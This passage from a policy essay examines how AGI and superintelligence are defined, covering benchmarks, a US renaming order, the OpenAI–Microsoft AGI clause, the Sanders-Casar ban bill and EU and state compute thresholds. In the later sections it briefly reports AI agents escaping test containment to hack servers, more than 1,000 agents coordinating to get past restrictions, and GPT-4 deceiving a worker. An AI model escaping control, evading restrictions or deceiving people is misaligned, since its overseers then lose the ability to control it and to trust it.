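A week after the release, AGI Society, a researchers' organisation with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with a wide range of tests proposed over the years. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine must converse like a person. To pass the coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten difficult tasks, and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus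 cited these tasks in his reply to Huang.

A model that only answers questions could pass Turing's test but not Wozniak's. Choosing between them therefore means taking a position on how much an AGI must be able to do by itself. None of the three requires a system to be dangerous.

Astra's results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on a test of extremely hard mathematics and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. The model scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, even with tools. People could cite the mathematics score to argue that Astra was an AGI, or the Humanity's Last Exam score to argue that it wasn't. ARC Prize warned that even a near-perfect score on its test, ARC-AGI-3, wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI.

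AGI Society also noted that people could easily credit Astra with another system's work. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not a reason to call Astra an AGI.

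The researchers whom Musser interviewed that month disagreed more about the meaning of AGI than about the model. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with language models, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks current systems still fall short, because a truly intelligent one would learn from far less text and use far less computing power. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and he thought it lacked a creative spark.

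All three could accept every test result in AGI Society's comparison and still disagree, because Agüera y Arcas cares most about breadth, Bach about efficiency and Goertzel about originality. None of these standards includes danger. Yet Musser's article opens with HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and *The Terminator*, before turning to Astra. Readers may still associate the term with danger even when researchers leave it out of the definition.

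Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. If AGI is defined by the capabilities of a well-educated adult, these people might take a claim of AGI to mean that a superhuman machine exists when it doesn't, or dismiss a real AGI because it doesn't seem superhuman.

### "Super Intelligence" by order

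Philosophers such as Cappelen doubt that anyone controls what words mean, and the US government soon provided a test case by trying to replace the term "artificial intelligence". On 19 September, President Trump complained on social media that the term was inaccurate and asked followers to vote for a replacement. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) reports that "Superior Intelligence" won the first round, with 41% of more than 64,000 votes on Truth Social and 41.5% of more than 226,000 on X. Three days later, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would use "super intelligence", which hadn't been one of the options.

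The same day, an official told the State Department bureau that deals with international organisations to replace "AI" with "SI" in all its documents and positions, according to *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026). The White House announced on 29 September that Trump had signed an executive order making the change across the executive branch (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).

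As Dickey explained the next day in *AI by any other name?*, the order changed the name but not the legal definition. "Super Intelligence" covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

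All four test systems would probably count as Super Intelligence under the order. Even the robotic lawn mower makes decisions that affect a real garden, to meet an objective its owner chose. As researchers use the term, none of the four is a superintelligence, because none is described as far better than people at nearly everything. The legal definition, read literally, might exclude a machine that set its own objectives, which is the kind many people fear most.

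Two sources give a rough picture of who adopted the name. Inside the Suits' small tracker, *The government stops saying AI* (2026), loaded the same government pages on several dates, and Giella looked at federal websites in early December.

| Who | Bound by the order? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| AI.gov | Yes | Used "AI" 45 times and the new name never on 2 October; had become "SI.gov" and dropped "AI" entirely by 29 October |
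| State Department page on AI supply chains | Yes | Called the project an effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times |
| Energy Department announcement | Yes | Used the new name, but half of the 12 research projects listed had "AI" in their titles |
| Elon Musk and Michael Dell | No | Used the new name in posts within days |
| CBS interviewer, speaking to Trump | No | Said "AI" throughout |
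| California state agencies | No | Kept "artificial intelligence" on the governor's orders |

Ordinary people seem to have ignored the change, though the evidence is limited. Charles (2026), in *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*, reports that CNN's Harry Enten looked at a month of Google searches and found that more people searched for "artificial intelligence" than for "super intelligence" in all 50 states. But the old name would still have led in every state if searches for the new name had risen from 1 to 30 for every 100 searches for the old one. Searches also don't show what people take a phrase to mean, and some people may have looked up the new name only to read about the row.

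Trump's authority therefore seems to have changed the wording of official documents within about a month, though not completely, and to have had little effect elsewhere. Linehan (2026) expected this in *Donald Trump's rebranding of AI is doomed from the start*, arguing that rebranding campaigns always come second to how people choose to speak. Ten weeks is a short trial, however. The wrong name for Madagascar had much longer to catch on, and nobody suspected the people who introduced it of trying to win an argument.

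The name "artificial intelligence" caught on without any official order. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose it in a 1955 funding application for a summer workshop, largely to distinguish the project from the rival field of cybernetics. McCarthy was naming something new, whereas Trump was trying to replace a name that nearly everyone already used. This comparison supports creating a new label for dangerous or autonomous systems over changing what "AGI" means.

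The order also shows how a word with two meanings can confuse a debate. In November, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". A month later, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. The two do disagree about AI policy, but Sanders was talking about machines that would surpass people, while Trump's term covers ordinary spam filters. A voter who read both statements could easily think that Trump wanted to build what Sanders wanted to ban. Representative Ted Lieu's approach would avoid this confusion. In a post on X that Giella quotes, Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that have reached the high bar of superintelligence or are close to it.

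### Experiments on wording

Too much else was happening in American politics to tell from the renaming how a word affects people's opinions. An experiment can isolate that effect by giving different people the same information in different words.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the term used for software that makes or supports decisions about people changes how people see it. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, they called the software "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm", a "computer program" or something else. The term affected what participants thought the software was like, including how complex it seemed, and how they judged it, including how much they trusted it.

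This is good evidence that a name can change opinions about a system when nothing else changes, but it doesn't show how people respond to "AGI" today. The studies came before ChatGPT, when few participants would have had much experience talking to an AI system. The terms were also neutral, so the studies didn't test whether a word that implies danger changes opinions more than one that doesn't.

A newer experiment includes danger, but not as part of a definition. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey of participants' views on AI before and after they read a packet of material. Four of the packets each described one of two kinds of AI system, in either humanlike or mechanical language. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe, large-scale risks to society.

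The Doomsday packet checked whether the survey could detect a change in people's views. If reading about catastrophe for a few minutes had no measurable effect, then finding no effect from humanlike language would mean little. But the packet changed the information people received as well as the wording, so even if it alarmed them, that wouldn't show that a definition of AGI could do the same.

To test how the definition of AGI affects people's worry, researchers could describe two equally capable systems, one that testers had found safe and one that could help someone attack a power grid. One group of participants would read a definition based on capability, a second would read one that included danger, and a third would read the capability definition with a separate hazard label. The researchers would then ask participants how worried they were about each system.

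The difference in worry between the dangerous system and the safe one would matter more than the total amount of worry. Suppose that 40% of people worry about each system under the capability definition. A vocabulary that raised only the dangerous system's figure to 60% would help people tell the two apart, whereas one that raised both figures to 60% would alarm people more without informing them better. The researchers should also deliberately mislabel some systems, since testers make mistakes and companies have reasons to choose a flattering label.

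Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. With 500 people in each group, the difference between results of 40% and 46% would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero.

### Forecasts and plans

Definitions also affect public debate through forecasts, because the predicted arrival date of AGI depends on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, reports that between two surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. A journalist could truthfully report either shift as experts changing their minds about AGI, but one headline would sound much more dramatic.

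RAND's own definition is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, but it stresses measurable performance at tasks rather than the pursuit of goals. The review separates three things a forecast might be about: what the technology can do, how widely people use it, and how far it has transformed society. RAND recommends basing safety and security measures on new capabilities, while changes to jobs policy can wait for observed effects on the labour market. An official who heard "AGI by 2030" might prepare for unemployment and neglect security if they assumed it meant mass automation, or do the opposite if they took it to mean capability.

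A shared definition would prevent this kind of mistake, but it wouldn't end the argument. RAND found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk even when they use the same definition. Two officials who accept the same forecast can also want different policies because they value different things. Confusion over the word probably causes less of the public disagreement than people think.

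RAND suggests that planners watch for specific events instead, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials could agree in advance to review their plans if either happened, without anyone having to announce that AGI had arrived. The first event is partly about autonomy, so planners would still track autonomy even if the definition of AGI didn't require it.

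### Alarm, false comfort and promotion

People who want danger left out of the definition worry that a frightening word will spread panic. But Sinha traces the alarm in September 2026 to two events. In one, AI agents in a test got past the barriers meant to contain them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Either event could frighten people who had no definition of AGI in mind.

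Polls don't isolate the effect of the word either. Charles cites a CNN poll in which 88% of Americans said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Both results show that many people dislike the idea of superhuman machines. Enten thinks Trump's new name could therefore backfire. That is plausible, but CNN published its poll before Trump signed the order, and neither result shows how the same people would have answered a question that used a different term.

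Warnings may also lose credibility when nothing bad follows. Setting a low threshold because disasters do so much damage would make this worse, since most of the systems it flags will turn out to be harmless. An engineer who understands why the threshold is low will keep taking precautions, but members of the public who have heard dozens of announcements that a dangerous AGI exists may stop listening. The nearest evidence is the swine flu pandemic, which lost WHO a good deal of trust. People had wrongly assumed that its definition of a pandemic required severe illness.

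That case also supports the opposite worry, that a definition that leaves out danger falsely reassures people. If a company announces an AGI and nothing terrible happens that week, people may conclude that the warnings were wrong. That would be a mistake, because a system can be dangerous for months before anyone misuses it. I know of no experiment that measures how often people reason this way, and a hazard label would help only those who noticed it.

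There is much better evidence that people use these words for promotion. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that "AGI" is a vague name for a technology that will supposedly bring endless abundance, and that it helps wealthy companies attract money and avoid accountability. They cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said we needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also think promises of AGI helped to justify a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives had passed.

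Their description of chatbots as programs that are proficient at one thing, predicting words, is hard to reconcile with Astra's score in mathematics. But their claim that people use the technology's name to avoid scrutiny doesn't depend on whether the technology works, and the events of 2026 support it. Brockman and Huang both had a commercial interest in saying that AGI had arrived, and neither offered a test that could have proved them wrong. The executive order is even plainer about its purpose, saying that the new name reflects the "limitless opportunities" that the technology will create.

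This is a weak argument for putting danger in the definition. Hanna and Bender object most to vagueness, and a capability definition with a published test would leave a company less room to announce AGI whenever it suited. They also point out that people who promise abundance and people who predict extinction both describe AGI as having almost godlike power. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, similarly complains that the language of AI in general puts far too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice.

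Danger can also be good publicity. A company that wants to impress investors might gladly say it has built something so powerful that only its own staff can handle it safely. If AGI were dangerous by definition, the company could imply all of this just by calling its system AGI.

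## Definitions as triggers in laws and contracts

The definition of AGI or superintelligence matters more in a contract or law than in a company's pitch to investors. A contract might cancel someone's rights once AGI arrives, or a law might send people to prison for building superintelligence. Because meeting the definition triggers these consequences, someone has to decide whether a particular system meets it.

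### What a legal definition must do

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists six requirements for legal definitions, drawn from EU and American law. A common example from legal philosophy helps explain them. Suppose a town bans vehicles from a park to protect children at play.

- The definition must not be over-inclusive. If "vehicle" covers wheelchairs, the rule bans things that endanger nobody.
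- It must not be under-inclusive. A galloping horse isn't a vehicle, but it could kill a child.
- It must be precise, so that a skateboarder can tell whether the rule applies.
- It must be understandable to people without expert knowledge.
- It should be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have. A weight limit would be precise, but the park keeper would have to carry scales.
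- It should be flexible enough to survive new technology. A ban on petrol cars would let in electric ones.

Over-inclusive laws can breach the EU's principle of proportionality, which bars laws from going further than their aims require. Precision matters especially in criminal law. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.

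Unlike Carnap's criteria, these don't include usefulness for discovery. A definition could help scientists find general laws without being a good trigger, or the reverse.

Schuett argues that no existing definition of "artificial intelligence" meets the most important requirements for a legal definition, and advises lawmakers not to use the term to set the scope of a law. Schuett recommends that they start from the risk they want to reduce and name the technique, application or capability that causes it. A law can address autonomy in this way without mentioning AGI. EU data protection law, for example, already regulates decisions that a machine makes without human involvement.

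Schuett expects any legal definition of general intelligence to be too vague, and suggests naming specific capabilities that could lead to it instead. One is recursive self-improvement, defined as an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". But a chess program that gets better by playing against itself also fits that definition. Replacing "AGI" with a specific capability therefore improves a legal definition only if the capability itself has clear limits.

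### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Companies can agree on almost any definition in a contract, so proportionality is rarely a problem. They still need a definition they can apply, because any dispute over its meaning will also be about money.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI later said on its website that Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology. The terms used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI.

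The charter gives no test for whether a system is AGI, and the board that would decide belonged to one of the two parties. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a definition from an interested party to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which people have reason to distrust even if it is technically sound. Microsoft would have lost access to technology it had paid for if the board had declared AGI too early, and would have kept rights that the agreement was meant to end if the board had declared it too late.

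In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Although the test sets a specific sum, deciding whether a system "could generate" it requires a forecast that depends on the market as well as the system's abilities. Suppose two companies have identical models, but one has no competitors and can set its own price, while the other has ten competitors and sells at cost. Only the first company's model could generate $100 billion in profits.

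Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI before anyone had declared it, limits on computing power would apply to its models.

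They amended the agreement again in April 2026, and several terms that had depended on AGI no longer did.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever progress the technology makes, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusively |
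| Where OpenAI may offer its models to other developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any company's cloud |

The panel was a better choice to certify AGI because its members would not be deciding for their own company. But the October announcement included no published test for them to apply, so they might have faced the same argument over what AGI means that researchers have had for years. The April amendment avoided that argument by using dates. When Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era five months later, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft did not depend on whether AGI had arrived.

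A date is about as precise and easy to apply as a trigger can be. It suits two companies that mainly need to know who pays whom and for how long, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which models to inspect.

### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require the department's approval before companies deployed advanced systems. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

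According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. The first, for general capability, is met if the system can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The second, for danger, is met if the system is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

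The capability test is much easier to pass than the usual meaning of "superintelligence" suggests. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the word generally means AI that surpasses AGI, which would only equal human reasoning. Under the summary's wording, a system that equalled people across a broad range of tasks would qualify, so the ban would begin at roughly the point where many definitions of AGI do. The news accounts of the bill, including Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), mention only systems that *exceed* human ability. This difference in wording could determine whether a model as good as a well-educated adult is legal or criminal.

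Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If the bill had been law and had used the summary's definition, a prosecutor might have quoted Brockman's comments about AGI.

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, quotes the general definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The table gives the two main tests and five of the six characteristics, with a rough judgment of what each would cover in late 2026.

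| Test | What it would probably catch today |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Leading general models, unless "exceeds" is the standard or courts read "broad range" strictly |
| Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Probably nothing |
| Could automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Leading models, including those that companies use only internally |
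| Could get round restrictions to hack into computers | Leading models, and some that anyone can download |
| Could help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Some leading models, and perhaps the protein-design tool |
| Could deceive humans | Nearly every chatbot, and a poker program that bluffs |
| Could modify its own functions | Coding agents with permission to edit their own software |

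"Probably nothing" is the least certain entry. In its October review, METR judged that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment mainly because their capabilities were limited, which suggests that they couldn't disempower humanity. But a model would need far less power to "undermine" a government. A large disinformation campaign might be enough, and if a court agreed, the test would cover far more models.

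The entry on deception is the clearest example of the list covering too much. GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker, and hardly anyone would now call it close to superintelligence. A lawyer for the maker of a poker program could argue that bluffing doesn't count because it couldn't lead to superintelligence. The prosecution could reply that by listing deception, Congress had already decided that it could. The same argument could arise over the protein-design tool, which might help someone make a toxin but has no prospect of becoming generally intelligent.

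Schuett noticed something similar in the EU's original proposal for an AI law. The proposal defined "AI", but what it covered depended mostly on lists of techniques and uses in its annexes, so the term itself was an "empty shell". In the Sanders-Casar bill, the precursor list would probably decide most cases. Investigators would seldom need to ask whether a system was superintelligent if they could show that it was good at hacking.

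### The argument over the ban

The sponsors base their case on events in 2026 and on what the companies had promised. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had, in some cases, escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In July, the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get past their restrictions, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice.

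The three companies had also said they would stop or pause development if their models advanced faster than their safeguards. Sanders and Casar argue that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. Casar told reporters that letting companies set rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. Cappelletti quotes two people in the industry who support the bill, a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

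Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The bill's sponsors wrote that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as precursors and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement without defining it.

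The objection that the bill would cover current models is partly a disagreement about policy. Sanders and Casar think current models are dangerous, so they wouldn't consider it a mistake for the definition to cover them. But covering them creates a problem within the bill, which treats advanced AI and superintelligence differently. Companies could resume work on advanced AI once the department had written its rules, whereas the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. If today's leading models already have a precursor characteristic, they would fall under the permanent ban, and the temporary pause would apply to few leading models.

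A company might be able to escape the ban by removing the forbidden skill, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Moonshot's experience suggests this would be hard. It removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The reference to AI research is also hard to apply because "greatly accelerate" has no number attached. Schlangen cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether doubling the rate of progress is a great acceleration, and it is a lot to ask them to guess when a wrong guess could mean prison.

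Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects more to the bill's ban than to its definition. He called for an AI agency in his 2023 Senate testimony, and he thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But he opposes a permanent ban adopted by only one country. The bill directs the United States to seek international agreements, though its ban wouldn't depend on them. A narrower definition wouldn't meet his objection, because the ban would still be permanent and limited to one country.

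A false alarm does more harm when the consequence is harsher, so under the error-cost rule, flagging a system requires a higher probability of danger. A broad list of dangerous abilities might be reasonable if it only triggered an inspection. The same list is much harder to defend as the boundary of a crime, unless missing a superintelligence would be so disastrous that almost any number of false alarms is acceptable. The bill's supporters more or less believe it would be. Casar has since shown interest in a narrower bill, telling an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress.

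### A duty to take part in tests

A year earlier, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a bill with a much milder trigger, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused, or that released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

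According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines an advanced system by the amount of computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't include danger, but the purpose of the bill's testing programme is to look for it. Testers would measure how likely a system was to cause serious incidents, try to break its safeguards, and study abilities such as copying itself or deceiving its operators.

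S. 2938 defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to operate autonomously for long periods. A very capable model that only answers questions and can't sustain a long project would not be superintelligent under the bill, but it could be under the Sanders-Casar summary. The bill's definition has less serious consequences, however, because nobody would go to prison if a system met it. The department would use it when advising Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and how the government might respond, including by taking over its development.

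S. 2938 would require testers to assess whether a model is dangerous, whereas S. 5493 makes danger a condition for a crime. If the Energy Department tests a harmless model under S. 2938, the developer loses some time and has to share some secrets. The tests could also show that the threshold was wrong, and the department would have to update its recommendations every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

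The disadvantage is that testing alone doesn't prevent deployment. S. 2938 would let a company deploy a system that did badly in the tests, as long as the company took part and provided what the department asked for. Congress would then need to pass another law to stop the deployment, and that could come too late to prevent harm.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with *systemic risk*. They must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act has no trigger based on AGI or superintelligence.

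Despite the name, a model enters this category mainly through its capabilities. It qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard changes with the technology, so Parliament doesn't have to rewrite the law whenever models improve. But because the standard is relative, the leading models would still qualify even if they all became harmless.

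The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. If its developer uses 20 trillion tokens instead, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption applies.

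A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering its performance in tests, its level of autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it.

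Autonomy therefore counts in the EU's assessment but is not required. The same is true of the number of users, which affects exposure but not what a model can do. A model could enter the category by becoming popular, so the category has some of the instability of a definition based on risk. This is less troubling in a law than in a theory of intelligence, because a fault in a model becomes more urgent when many hospitals rely on it.

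### State laws and the trouble with computing power

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

The law defines *catastrophic risk* separately. The term covers incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. This definition affects what a developer's plan must address, but not which models count as frontier models. California has in effect separated the rule for what belongs to the class from the rule for which harms matter, as the OECD did for PFASs.

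New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers, developers above the same revenue threshold will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered some cheaper models trained to imitate a frontier model. Its drafters evidently saw that such training could copy many of a model's abilities without repeating the computation that produced them.

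Computing power does very well on two of Schuett's requirements, because it is precise and developers can estimate it from their own records. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, an advantage that no test of capability or danger offers. A law that uses this measure can therefore impose precautions before the model exists.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations probably misses some of the models it is meant to catch. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated how many operations the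 training took.

If those totals include everything that California's law counts, some of the world's most capable models are not "frontier models" under it. S. 2938 would not cover them either. Anthropic may still have duties as a company because of its other models, but a law that exempts a leading model while covering a weaker one from a less efficient developer is both under-inclusive and over-inclusive.

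Kaplan works for a company that these laws regulate, and outsiders can't easily check the numbers, but their direction is what one would expect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a level of capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A model that crosses California's threshold today could have an equally capable successor in 2028 that falls below even the EU's lower threshold.

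Lawmakers could lower the threshold by a factor of six every year to keep up with the most efficient developers, but the law would then also cover more and more models from developers who used the same amount of computing power less efficiently. Or they could use computing power to decide which models to look at first and then rely on tests, as the EU can when it designates a model below its threshold. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a law might do better to measure a company's total computing power than the amount it used on one model.

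### Approval before release

Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, rely more on tests. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department establish evaluations for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

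The three bills place the decision at different points. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which removes the incentive to avoid testing, as with pesticides in the EU. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER bill is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

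All three need a way to decide which models are advanced enough to evaluate, and could use computing power, test scores or the size of the developer. A mistake in that decision would matter less than in the Sanders-Casar bill if it led only to an evaluation. It would matter more under MONITOR than under FRONTIER, because a harmless model that needed a licence might wait months for one.

A trigger based on release can also miss models that companies keep for themselves. OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem came from an internal model more capable than the one it was selling. A licence to release wouldn't cover such a model while it stayed inside the company, even though an agent can escape without its model being released. Evaluators working inside the company could examine it. The Sanders-Casar bill avoids this gap by explicitly covering internal deployment.

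### Comparing the triggers

No trigger here avoids both kinds of error, and they differ a good deal in who has the last word.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who certifies | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, original terms | Whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work | OpenAI's board | An early declaration by the board | A late declaration, or none |
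| AGI clause, reported profit test | Whether systems could earn about $100 billion | The companies themselves | A narrow product that sells very well | A very capable model that sells at cost |
| AGI clause, October 2025 | AGI, with no published test | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | A panel with a low standard | A panel with a high one, or no declaration to verify |
| S. 5493 (Sanders-Casar) | Human-level ability, power to disempower humanity, or a precursor | A new department, and courts in criminal cases | Ordinary chatbots and narrow tools | Dangerous abilities that are not on the list |
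| S. 2938 (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Computing power used in training | Energy Department | Weak models trained wastefully | Strong models trained efficiently |
| EU AI Act | Capability relative to the leading models, presumed from computing power | European Commission | Leading models that are harmless | Efficient models that the Commission hasn't yet examined |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Computing power, with revenue for the heaviest duties | The developer, subject to state enforcement | Weak models trained wastefully | Efficient models, and strong ones from small companies |
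| MONITOR Act | Results of a federal evaluation | Commerce Department regulator | Harmless models that have to wait for approval | Models that a company uses only internally |

In 2009, governments that had tied vaccine orders to WHO's highest alert level found that a trigger can work as written and still bring the wrong response. The AI laws reduce this risk when they first require a report or a test, which officials can follow with stronger measures.

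Autonomy makes little difference to most of these triggers, as the four test systems show. A model that only answers questions and the same model running as an agent used the same computing power in training, so California, New York and S. 2938 would treat them alike. The European Commission could consider the agent's autonomy and tools, but only when assessing the model individually. A lawmaker worried mainly about unsupervised agents would need a rule about deployment, such as one requiring a person to approve certain actions.

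Almost none of these rules cover the protein-design tool. It isn't a general-purpose or foundation model, so the EU's systemic-risk rules and the state laws don't apply to it, and it needs far less computing power than the threshold in S. 2938. Only the weapons item on the Sanders-Casar list might cover it, and then its maker could face the same penalties as someone who had built a superintelligence. A rule written for biological design tools could be much milder and more exact, such as requiring makers to check who is asking for a toxin.
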